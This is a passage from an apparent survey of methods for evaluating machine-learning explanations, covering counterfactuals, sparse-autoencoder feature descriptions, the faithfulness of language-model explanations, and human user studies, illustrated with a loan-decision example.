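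Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) object in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* that no one had shown which distance measure matches what people find close or plausible. A house with 2.312 rooms is numerically very close to a house with two, but the comparison is meaningless. In one example with recordings of brain activity, a computed counterfactual was about ten times closer to the original than a real recording was (a distance of 3.88 against 38.29), but it had a spike that made it unlike the real data. The preferred number of feature changes also varied between papers, from one or two to as many as 30.

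Whether someone could act on a counterfactual depends on facts about that person, which are not in the model. The cancer patient's counterfactual flips the prediction by lowering the number of affected lymph nodes, which no patient can choose to do. Real actions can also change several features at once. If Alice spends two years improving her credit score, she will be two years older, and the tester should update her age in the changed application.

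### Descriptions of neurons and learned features

Concept explanations describe parts inside a network. For example, a neuron produces a number, its activation, for each input, and might be described as "responds to pets". In language models, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. They call these entries features, though they are learned patterns rather than input facts such as Alice's income. Other language models usually write the descriptions.

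Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a neuron that responds to pets. The test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron is active for the first three. The usual scores are:

recall = active images that match the description / all active images  
precision = active images that match the description / all matching images  
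overlap = images that are active and match / images that are active or match

| Description | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In a common evaluation, people see the images that activate a neuron most and judge whether the description fits them. This measures only recall, so for a neuron that responds to pets, "animal" scores as well as "pet". Precision alone doesn't penalize descriptions that are too narrow, so "dog" and "cat" also get a perfect score.

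Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 methods for scoring neuron descriptions by making correct descriptions worse. They randomly removed half of the matching labels to imitate a description that is too narrow, and randomly doubled the number of labels to imitate one that is too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Only five methods passed, including overlap and the correlation between labels and activation. Most of the failures involved neurons that are rarely active, which is a serious problem for SAEs because they are trained to keep most features inactive. On neurons with a known role, correlation was best at separating right descriptions from wrong ones, at 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.67 for recall.

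The same weakness affects SAE evaluations. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that one common scoring method depends too heavily on recall, so broad descriptions score well even when they are inaccurate. It also reports that significant differences between SAE designs have been hard to find with automatic description scores.

A stronger test uses new inputs. *SAEExplainer* (2026) has a language model write texts from the description and checks whether they trigger the feature. But every text about dogs would trigger a pet feature, so "dog" would pass. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, add near misses, which are related texts that should not trigger the feature:

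A = share of matching texts that trigger the feature  
B = share of near misses that don't  
input score = 2AB / (A + B)

If half the near misses for "dog" are about cats and half are about wolves, and only the cats trigger the feature, then A is 1, B is 0.5 and the score is 0.67. The quality of this test depends on the language model that writes the near misses. If all of them had been about wolves, "dog" would have scored 1.

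A good score may not reflect anything the model learned. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites experiments in which features from trained and randomised language models got similar average scores in several settings. Even in an untrained model, a simple pattern in the text, such as a particular word, can produce a feature that is easy to describe. A randomised model is therefore a useful control here, as it is for saliency maps.

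### Checking the effect of a learned feature

Researchers can also test a feature's description by amplifying the feature while the model writes and checking whether the text changes as the description predicts. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) amplified the described feature and two random ones, producing three sets of texts. Another language model then had to pick the set that matched the description, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

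They found that descriptions based on the texts that activate a feature were usually best at predicting its activation, while descriptions based on the words it promotes did better on the output test. The differences were often 15 to 30 percentage points. One feature was active mainly on sentences about business and competition but promoted the idea of war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". A description that covered only one of these would pass one test and probably fail the other.

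Features commonly seem to respond to one thing and promote another. Liu and colleagues found this in 70.7% of features with reliable descriptions of both input and output. Their example is a feature that responds to cats and promotes words such as "cute". They score an output description by the promoted words it covers, with a penalty for including words the feature suppresses. Their system, DAFI, uses test results to revise its descriptions for up to ten rounds. It scored 66.7% on output, compared with 27.8% for a method from Gur-Arieh's group that works without revision. Some of that lead may come from fitting the test, since DAFI revises its descriptions using the same type of score.

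For the output test, the researcher should change only the feature. An SAE reproduces the model's activity imperfectly, so replacing the activity with the SAE's version would add an error to the intended change. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that avoids this:

new activity = old activity + D(z′ − z)

where z and z′ are the feature values before and after the edit and D converts them into the model's activity. Any difference in output then comes from the edit.

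But the edit can succeed without showing how the model normally works. Lamsiyah's group discusses a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues, which a small version of Alice's bank can illustrate. Suppose the bank's network has two internal units. Unit A is 1 for applicants with unsteady earnings and 0 for others, but it has no connection to the output. Unit B affects the output but is always 0 in ordinary use. The researcher finds a "feature" that combines A and B equally.

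An applicant with unsteady earnings has activity (1, 0), and one with steady earnings has (0, 0). The researcher replaces the part of the unsteady applicant's activity that lies along the combined feature with the steady applicant's. This removes (½, ½) and leaves (½, −½). The output changes because B is now −½. But A never affects the output, and B never changes without the edit. The edit therefore created a route that the network doesn't use, which makes the feature appear to carry the effect of unsteady earnings.

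A failed edit can also mislead, because a second route may take over when the researcher removes a feature the model uses. Results can depend on the data as well: *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) warns that an edit to a feature linking gender and profession might fail in texts where the two aren't associated. Interventions therefore give good evidence about what a feature can do in the contexts tested, but evidence about the model's normal mechanism also requires tests of the proposed route and its alternatives.

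### Changing a factor and reading the reasons

When a language model explains an answer in words, the tester can change something in the question and see whether the answer and the stated reasons change together. Suppose a model reads loan applications and approves one from an applicant with "a job in retail". The tester inserts "temporary" before "job", and the model rejects the application. If the new explanation mentions only the applicant's debts, it has left out the factor that changed the decision.

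*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) describes a standard form of this test, in which an explanation fails if an inserted word changes the answer but doesn't appear in the explanation. A model can pass every time by repeating the whole question as its explanation.

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Camburu and colleagues, 2024) reduces this problem by measuring how far each inserted word shifts the output probabilities, then correlating the shift with whether the explanation mentions the word. Suppose four words shift the probability by 0.40, 0.30, 0.02 and 0.01. If the explanations mention only the first two, the correlation is about 0.98. If the explanations repeat everything, they mention influential and irrelevant words alike, so there is no correlation between the mentions and the shifts.

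An explanation can mention the inserted word without giving it as a reason. "The applicant's temporary job is not a concern" contains the word but denies its effect, so the tester has to read how the word is used. Cases where the reasons change but the answer stays the same are harder to interpret. The input may have contained two sufficient grounds for refusal, and the model switched from one to the other, or the model may have generated a plausible text that had little to do with the decision.

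These tests apply to the reasoning a model writes before its answer as well as to explanations it writes afterwards. Reasoning written before the answer can be part of the computation that produces it, so the tester can also alter that reasoning and check whether the answer changes to match. If it does, the reasoning affects the answer, but it may still leave out other influences.

### Predicting outputs from an explanation

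A broader test is whether the text helps someone predict what the model will do with other inputs. The evaluator can be a person or, much more cheaply, a language model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) does this in two phases:

prediction without the explanation = P(x, y, x′)  
prediction with the explanation = P(x, y, e, x′)

Here P is the evaluator, x the original input, y the model's answer to it, e the explanation and x′ a changed input. The tester runs the model on x′ to get the answer the evaluator should predict. If the evaluator is right on 70 of 100 changed inputs without the explanation and 82 with it, the gain is 12 percentage points.

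The phase without the explanation matters because a capable evaluator can often guess the model's answer from the question alone. The evaluator's instructions in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) state that the model is not always correct, because the evaluator might otherwise solve the problem itself and predict the right answer.

Recent results conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested frontier models in seven domains and found that their explanations helped evaluators predict their behaviour. It also found signs that models have an advantage in explaining themselves. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, and found that explanations from two Qwen models did not improve predictions by any of five evaluators, which ranged from a small Gemma model to Claude Opus 4.8.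 The results may differ because models explain ordinary answers more informatively than unusual ones, but the studies also tested different models.

Training the Qwen models to explain themselves produced explanations that helped weak evaluators but hurt strong ones, because they contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. Weak evaluators may have gained because their own guesses were poor. The gain therefore depends partly on the evaluator, so a report of it should name the evaluator and give its score without the explanation.

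Like surrogate fidelity, prediction accuracy measures agreement with the model's outputs. An evaluator may predict well from an explanation that names income when the model uses credit score, if the two change together in the test cases. The test therefore has to change inputs so that the stated reason and its likely alternatives lead to different predictions.

### An agentic benchmark

In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (May 2026), Kim, Mun and colleagues applied the prediction test to systems in which a language model chooses explanation tools and turns their results into text. They introduced a benchmark based on Crafter, a survival game in which a player gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. They trained three models to play it: one seeks diamonds, another hoards items and the third avoids attacking monsters. Two of these models may take the same action for different reasons,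 so general knowledge of the game is not enough to explain them.

The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with a model, a game state and a question such as why the model made a pickaxe instead of a sword. After a system answers, an evaluator language model derives five predictions from the answer. Each consists of a claim, a change to the game state and the action the model should then take. The researchers make the change, run the game-playing model and compare its action with the prediction. The faithfulness score is the share of correct predictions. The evaluator can design a poor test, but the game-playing model's action determines whether a prediction is correct.

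Kim's group also proposed FAX, a system that checks its own draft before answering. It splits the draft into claims and tests uncertain ones by running the model on changed states. For example, if the draft attributes a stone pickaxe to a plan to collect iron, FAX can remove the iron from the state and see whether the action changes. It then drops or rewrites claims that fail.

| System | Faithfulness | Informativeness |
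|---|---|---|
| Raw output of several explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| FAX without the checking step | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| FAX with general reflection instead of tests | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.90 |

The reflection version shows that rewriting alone doesn't explain the improvement. However, FAX makes extra queries to the model to check its claims, and the benchmark scores systems with the same kind of query. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test a system that makes as many extra queries without aiming them at specific claims. The results therefore support checking against the model, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from choosing good claims to check.

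On three familiar tabular datasets, about diabetes, reoffending and credit, the language model without tools scored 0.74 and FAX scored 0.70. A random explanation would score about 0.5. The language model had never queried the classifiers, but it could do well by knowing, for example, that high glucose goes with diabetes. After the researchers removed the most important feature from each dataset and retrained the classifiers, FAX scored 0.71, while the language model's score fell to 0.60 according to the paper's results table, or 0.68 according to its text. General knowledge had probably raised the language model's original score, so a high score on familiar data is weak evidence that an explanation describes a particular model.

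### Why informativeness needs its own score

The explanation "Several aspects of your application contributed to this decision" can't fail a test, because it is compatible with anything the bank's model might do when Alice's application is changed. "Changing your first name would not have affected the decision" is testable and probably true, but it gives her almost no information.

The problem affects any procedure that takes its tests from the explanation. Suppose the bank instead chooses ten changes to Alice's application in advance, and an evaluator predicts the result of each only where the text supports a prediction:

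| Text | Right | Wrong | No prediction | Accuracy of predictions | Right out of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 6 | 2 | 2 | 75% | 60% |
| Cautious | 2 | 0 | 8 | 100% | 20% |
| Vague | 0 | 0 | 10 | None to score | 0% |

The cautious text scores highest if only accuracy is measured, and the vague one gets no score. Counting all ten cases shows how much of the model's behaviour each text covers. The two-phase test with inputs fixed in advance has a similar effect, because a vague text does not help the evaluator and so produces no gain.

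Kim and colleagues' evaluator writes different tests for each explanation, so an explanation that describes a few simple behaviours may get easier tests. The researchers therefore score informativeness separately, by asking a language model how much relevant content the explanation contains. This score identifies nearly empty explanations, but it doesn't distinguish true content from false. The language model without tools scored 0.85 for informativeness even though most predictions derived from its explanations were wrong. The researchers suggest also testing each explanation on a fixed set of game states, which would measure coverage by the behaviour the explanation correctly predicts rather than by how detailed it sounds.

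## Understanding and usefulness: tests with people

Suppose a loan officer at Alice's bank can overrule the model. The officer reads Alice's attribution, sees that credit score (+0.20) adds most to her predicted risk, and opens her credit file. The low score comes from a few late payments during a hospital stay. The model has no record of the stay, but the officer can take it into account. Alice reads the same four numbers. She already knew her credit was poor, and she wants to know how far her score has to rise. The attribution doesn't show that 80 more points would be enough.

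The explanation is useful to the officer and nearly useless to Alice, yet it passes the credit-score swap whoever is reading.

### Why these properties depend on the reader

Whether readers can understand an explanation depends partly on what they already know. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, recruited only students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, because the explanations relied on ideas such as conditional probability. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, tested 340 people recruited online after excluding another 300 who failed a short comprehension check, so their results describe only slightly more than half of the people who took the check.

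The relevance of an explanation depends on the reader's purpose. In *SoK*, a review of explanations in computer security, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) point out that an analyst may use an explanation to see why a model flagged a file as malicious, while an attacker may use it to find the model's weaknesses.

Control is difficult to test for the same reason. A tester can confirm that a screen accepts a different income, but not that Alice would think of entering one. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) describes a meta-analysis of 97 user studies in which interactive explanations improved trust, satisfaction and comprehension. A direct test would compare a group using an interactive display with a group using a fixed display of the same content.

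The effect on decisions depends on what the reader was missing. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove this for an ideal decision-maker, who sees the input and the model's output and knows exactly how they relate to the truth. The explanation method computes its explanation from that input and output, so the explanation can't add any information about the truth:

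best expected result with input, output and explanation = best expected result with input and output

Real people can still gain from an explanation because they don't make perfect use of the facts they have. How much they gain therefore depends on how they would have decided without it, which a tester can learn only by observing them.

Researchers use five main designs:

| Participant's task | Property measured | Control needed |
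|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's output | Understanding of the model's behaviour | The same inputs without explanations |
| Predict the output after a change to the input | Understanding of what the output depends on | The same inputs, outputs and changes without explanations |
| Find the model's errors | Ability to tell when the model is wrong | The same right and wrong outputs without explanations |
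| Decide with the model's help | Effect on decisions | People with no model, people who see only its output, and ideally people who see a meaningless explanation |
| Rate the explanation | Satisfaction, trust or perceived clarity | Ratings of the same outputs with no explanation or a meaningless one |

### Predicting the model's output

A forward-simulation test can be too easy. LIME, for example, displays a predicted probability, so a participant who sees LIME's explanation of a case can simply read off the answer. Hase and Bansal avoided this by explaining one set of cases and testing people on another:

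1. Participants study 16 examples with the true answers and the model's outputs.
2. They predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new cases.
3. They study the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predict the outputs for the same new cases again.

The model was wrong on half of the cases, so participants couldn't succeed by guessing the true answer. In a second test, participants saw a case, its true answer, the model's output and an altered version of the case. They predicted the model's output for the altered version, first without explanations and then with explanations of the original outputs. The alteration flipped the output half of the time.

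The study collected 2,166 answers from 32 students. One model predicted whether film reviews were positive, and another used census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Besides LIME, the researchers tested Anchor, which gives rules; a prototype method, which shows a similar known case; and a boundary method, which shows a series of edits that flips the output. They also tested a composite of all four. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the same answers grouped first by data and then by test.

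| Method | Reviews | Census | Forward test | Altered-case test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | **11.3** | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | **9.5** |
| Boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| Composite | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Only the two results in bold are statistically significant, and the margins of error are about 8 to 13 points. With twenty comparisons, we would expect about one to pass the usual 5% threshold even if no method helped. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but participants also studied the examples twice and answered the same questions twice. A separate group that repeated everything without explanations would show how much practice contributed.

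Bin Rawshan's group compared two forms of explanation for a neural network that classified wines or mushrooms from six features. Some participants saw the weights of a linear formula, others saw the rules of a decision tree, and a third group saw a mixture. The formula and the tree each agreed with the network on 90% of the test cases. When participants could see the explanation, they predicted the network's output for mushrooms more accurately from rules (78.7%) than from weights (65.6%). For wine, predictions from weights were more accurate (72.3% against 63.9%) when participants had to remember the explanation.

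Participants also had to change one feature to flip the network's output. For wine, they succeeded 43.6% of the time after learning weights and 26.8% after learning rules. This is surprising because only the rules included thresholds. The likely reason is that the tree's thresholds differed from the network's. People who had learned rules made smaller changes, which may have crossed the tree's threshold without changing the network's output. There was no clear difference for mushrooms. Bin Rawshan and colleagues note that earlier comparisons of rules and weights also conflict, and they think the better form depends on the task and the data.

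### Finding the model's errors

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two features or eight. Some participants saw its weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only its predicted price. The two-feature and eight-feature versions gave the same rounded price for almost every apartment, so the groups differed only in how much of the model they saw.

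In the first experiment, 1,250 people each judged twelve apartments in New York. Those who had a model guessed what price it would predict, saw its actual prediction and then estimated what the apartment had sold for. A control group had no model. The last two apartments had one bedroom but two or three bathrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing the price it would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the price from the eight-feature model. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw weights corrected the inflated price less than people who didn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same results.

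The third experiment had 1,000 participants, who estimated every price before they learned about the model. The researchers then measured reliance as

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's price − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a model price of $1.4 million and settles on $1.3 million has a weight of 0.75. In a pilot, participants saw the model before they had made all their first estimates, and those who were shown its two weights started using them to make the remaining ones. This would have spoiled the comparison, so the researchers moved all the first estimates to the beginning.

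Weight of advice was about the same for the two-feature model with visible weights and the eight-feature model without them. The difference in error correction also disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the odd floor plans, and that estimating first made people notice them. In the fourth experiment, with 800 people, showing the weights again made error correction worse, except when a message warned participants that the apartment was unusual. The effect of an explanation can therefore depend on whether people make their own estimate first and whether they are warned about unusual cases.

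### Deciding with the model's help

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people who predict an AI's answers respond to explanations in the same way as people who use the AI to make decisions. Both groups saw pictures of meals, and the question was whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered correctly 75% of the time and explained its answers with either four pictures of similar meals or a list of ingredients it had recognised.

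In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the second, 102 people gave their own answer: 18 with no AI, 19 with only the AI's recommendation and 65 with explanations too.

| Result | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: correct answers | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: share who preferred this form | 62% | 38% |
| Deciding: share who preferred this form | 37% | 63% |
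| Deciding: correct answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding: correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The preference reversed between the two tasks. People making decisions preferred the ingredient list, although they caught more of the AI's errors with the pictures. Buçinca's group suggest that predicting the AI's answer forces people to study its explanations, whereas people making a decision can skip them and accept the recommendation.

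Participants' accuracy was 46% without the AI, 68% with its recommendation alone and 74% with explanations. Even with explanations, they were no more accurate than the AI alone, which scored 75%. The gain from explanations is less certain than the reported significance suggests, because the analysis seems to treat about 2,000 answers as independent when only 84 people gave them.

More recent studies have mostly found that explanations change confidence or reliance more than accuracy. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases with one of eight versions of Shapley attributions or with no explanation. Depending on the version, the odds of a correct decision were 0.76 to 1.19 times the odds without an explanation. None of these differences was statistically clear, but the margins of error don't rule out a moderate benefit or harm.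 Three of the versions raised the odds of higher reported confidence by about 50%.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people followed an AI's predictions more often when a language model explained them. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, which would explain why people's accuracy hardly changed.

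Explanations have helped on some tasks. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022), people solved mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations made them less likely to accept wrong answers on hard mazes, but not on easy or medium ones. People may check an explanation only when checking takes less effort than solving the maze themselves.

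Even when an explanation clearly helps people, its content may have little to do with the benefit. Guo's group reanalysed an earlier study in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Heatmaps from LIME raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7. The margins of error overlap, so it is unclear how much LIME added beyond random highlighting. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more carefully. Without the random heatmaps, the researchers might have credited LIME with all 10 points.

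Guo and colleagues reanalysed another study, on product reviews, in which explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. They calculate that the explanations carried little useful information beyond what people's unaided answers reflected. They recommend testing people without explanations first, to find out whether there is room for improvement.

The choice of comparison also affects conclusions about the whole field. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents carry out and update, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers and found that people working with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) instead compared the combination with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, and found that the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations. Guo's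 group report that explanations made no significant difference to decision quality in the 2024 meta-analysis, although roughly half of the experiments provided them.

### Objections to human studies

The meal experiment gives some support to the objection that user studies favour simple explanations, because the people predicting the AI found the pictures less demanding and preferred them. Hase and Bansal also asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the model gave its output. The composite was among the highest rated, but it didn't clearly improve predictions. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so the ratings may have been unrelated to usefulness.

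Researchers usually respond by replacing ratings with tasks that have a right answer. They can also stop participants from relying on what they already believe, as Bin Rawshan's group did in a preliminary study by calling the two kinds of mushroom "Type 1" and "Type 2" instead of poisonous and edible. But the task has to resemble the real one, since predicting the AI's answers would have misled Buçinca's group about what people prefer when they make decisions. Even asking people to think aloud may change the result. When 11 people did the decision task while describing their thoughts, 8 preferred the pictures, as had most of the people predicting the AI.

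Participants may also blame an explanation for the model's mistakes or credit it with the model's successes. Hase and Bansal told people to ignore whether the model was right. Average ratings on the census data were still higher when it was right (5.09) than when it was wrong (4.64), but the difference wasn't significant. Giving every group the same outputs, as in the apartment experiments, stops differences in model quality from affecting the comparison. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reveals the prediction and the explanation in separate stages so researchers can measure the effect of each.

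Such designs have drawbacks. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) warns that people who have just made their own decision may be less willing to follow the AI. Its participants therefore completed every case alone before seeing any again with the AI. The study also included more AI errors than would normally occur, to measure over-reliance better. This is sensible, but average accuracy in such a study doesn't predict average accuracy in ordinary use.

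The objection about sample size is harder to answer. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 user studies and found that 88.2% gave no reason for their sample size. In 68.2%, the researchers drew conclusions about people or users in general, and such claims were no more common in the larger studies. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of experiments with saliency maps, reports that almost half included no statistical analysis.

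The number of participants a study needs varies widely between tasks. *OpenHEXAI* (2024) calculated from its own results on six experimental conditions that detecting differences in accuracy would take 154 participants on a set of German credit records, but 22,395 on another dataset. A small study that finds no effect may therefore provide little evidence about the explanation. Researchers can estimate the number they need from a pilot, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh's group did. That group and Buçinca's also repeated their own main experiments and got the same main results. This is reassuring, though a repeat by the same team can share the original's flaws.

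Human studies are also uncommon, but estimates differ. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found them in 128 of 18,254 papers. It may have missed some because its search first narrowed the papers to the 253 that explicitly mentioned terms such as "user experiments". Nadeem's group found user studies in 14% of the security work they reviewed, and Nauta's review found them in 22% of 312 papers.

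### Why approval is the wrong test of faithfulness

Suppose the bank secretly replaces its model with one that still gives Alice a risk of 0.62 but uses only her income. The old attribution is now false, but the officer will find it as clear and convincing as before. Because the officer's rating doesn't change with the model, it fails Shanklin and colleagues' condition that a measure of faithfulness must depend on the model's scores.

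The meal experiment is close to a real case of this. The AI was simulated, so there was no trained model for the explanations to describe, but people who saw explanations trusted the AI more than people who saw only its recommendations (3.56 versus 3.17 on a five-point scale).

Judging an explanation's faithfulness by people's decisions can lead to the opposite mistake, underrating a faithful explanation. The apartment experiments showed people the model's actual weights, which were a perfectly faithful explanation. In three of the four experiments, seeing the weights made people worse at correcting the model's errors. Measuring faithfulness by error correction would therefore have given the weights a low score.

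Prediction tasks are closer to a test of faithfulness, because the right answer is whatever the model outputs, but people can also predict wrongly because they misread the explanation. If swap tests have already supported the attribution and officers still predict the model's outputs poorly, the bank should first check how it presents the attribution.

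## Automatic substitutes for human participants

The bank can't run a study with loan officers every time it rewords a notice. Researchers have the same problem, so they often use a proxy score, a number computed automatically in place of a human response. For example, they may count the reasons in a notice instead of testing how well people understand it.

Doshi-Velez and Kim think such proxies are most appropriate after experiments with people have validated them. Shorter explanations count in a new method's favour only if someone has shown that shorter explanations help. Doshi-Velez and Kim leave open which proxies suit which tasks. A score that works for a quick decision at a hospital bedside may not work for a scientist who has days to study a model.

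| Proxy | What it measures | What it assumes about people |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Number of features, rules or lines | Every item takes similar effort, and readers don't need what is missing |
| Entropy | How evenly the attribution is spread over the features | An explanation is easier when a few features dominate |
| Overlap | Agreement with regions or words that people marked | The evidence people would use is the evidence an explanation should show |
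| Simulated user | A language model's answers or ratings | The language model ranks explanations as people would |

### Size and entropy

The size of an attribution is the number of features i with φᵢ ≠ 0. The size of a set of rules may be the number of rules, lines or conditions. Alice's attribution has a size of 4, even though education contributes almost nothing to it.

Entropy allows for such differences. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, first turn the attributions into shares and then combine them:

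pᵢ = |φᵢ| / Σ|φⱼ|  
entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Alice's shares are 61% for credit score, 27% for income, 3% for education and 9% for age, which give an entropy of 0.98. Entropy here ranges from 0, when one feature has the entire share, to ln 4, or 1.39, when all four shares are equal. Bhatt's group argue for this score because people can't process much information at once, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the same reason for using it. Subhash and colleagues caution that entropy may not match how people think of complexity.

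A shorter explanation can omit what the user needs. Suppose another applicant, Dan, has a predicted risk of 0.70, and the bank still refuses anyone above 0.50. Giving Dan the reference applicant's credit score would lower his risk by 0.14, and giving him the reference income would lower it by 0.12. The two effects add up, and no other feature affects the prediction.

| Reasons in the notice | Size | Entropy | Dan's risk after correcting them | Decision |
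|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | Refuse |
| Credit score and income | 2 | 0.69 | 0.44 | Approve |

Both proxies favour the first notice, but Dan could do everything it suggests and be refused again.

The same preference can affect how researchers combine explanations. Bhatt and colleagues point out that if one method attributes everything to the first feature and another attributes everything to the second, each explanation has an entropy of 0, but their average has the highest possible entropy for two features. They designed procedures that combine explanations without exceeding the entropy of any of them. In this case, the combined explanation could name only one feature, even if the model used both.

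Subhash and colleagues also describe effective complexity, the smallest number of important features needed to keep the model's loss within a chosen tolerance. For Dan, keeping only the credit score and replacing the income gives a risk of 0.58, which is 0.12 too low. That exceeds a tolerance of 0.03, so the effective complexity is 2. This measure requires running the model, and it indicates how long an explanation needs to be rather than rewarding short explanations.

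### What slows people down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested several kinds of explanation size on people. The explanations were sets of rules for recommending meals or medicines to aliens, so participants could not rely on existing knowledge. The researchers recruited 900 people online for six experiments and kept 367, excluding most of the others for failing practice questions. Participants used the rules to work out a recommendation, check one, or decide whether a change in the alien's situation would affect the correctness of a recommendation.

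The rules sometimes contained new concepts, which were combinations of conditions that appeared in several lines. Some versions named each concept and defined it separately, while others wrote it out in full wherever it was needed. The table shows the estimated change in response time, in seconds, for correct answers.

| Change to the rules | Meals | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 | +1.2 |
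| One more item in each line's recommendation | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Concepts written out instead of named | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | +0.9 | +1.9 |

Concepts had statistically clear effects for both meals and medicines, while repetition had no clear effect for either. In the paper's results table, the effects of lines and items are clear only for medicines, but in its text they are clear only for meals.

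These results meet Doshi-Velez and Kim's condition for one proxy and one task, because the number of new concepts predicts how long people take to apply a set of rules. The evidence for the number of lines is weaker. A count that weighted lines and concepts equally would also be a poor proxy, because a concept took five to six times as long as a line. People were faster with fewer, longer lines than with more, shorter ones that referred to named concepts, so a score that penalised only long lines would favour the slower version.

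None of the changes had a clear effect on accuracy. Lage's group had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so difficult rules may have slowed them down instead of causing errors. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier version of the work, also found a strong effect on time and little on accuracy. Participants' difficulty ratings mostly followed response time, but Lage and colleagues note that faster participants in effect earned more per hour, which may have influenced their preferences.

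Evidence from other tasks conflicts. In the apartment experiments, people predicted a two-feature model more accurately than an eight-feature one when they could see the weights. But Lage's group cite a study of a recommendation system in which more complete explanations helped people form an accurate picture of it. They cite other studies in which larger models were sometimes easier to understand, and one of clinical advice in which very detailed explanations increased both trust and over-reliance, while short explanations or none reduced both. Shorter explanations may therefore save time without improving understanding, and their effect on reliance should be tested separately.

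### Overlap with human annotations

For overlap scores, people first mark the words or pixels that they think justify an answer. Let E be the set that the explanation marks and H the set that people marked. As with neuron descriptions, precision is the share of E that lies in H, and recall is the share of H that lies in E. Two other scores combine both kinds of error:

overlap = |E ∩ H| / |E ∪ H|  
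F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose people mark "acting is superb" in a film review and the explanation marks "is superb". The overlap is 2/3, precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8.

In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) assembled seven text datasets with human-marked evidence. They count a passage as a match if its overlap with a human-marked passage is above 0.5. For attributions, they vary the number of top-ranked words included and measure the area under the precision-recall curve. Image researchers often use the pointing game, which checks only whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a human-drawn box around the object.

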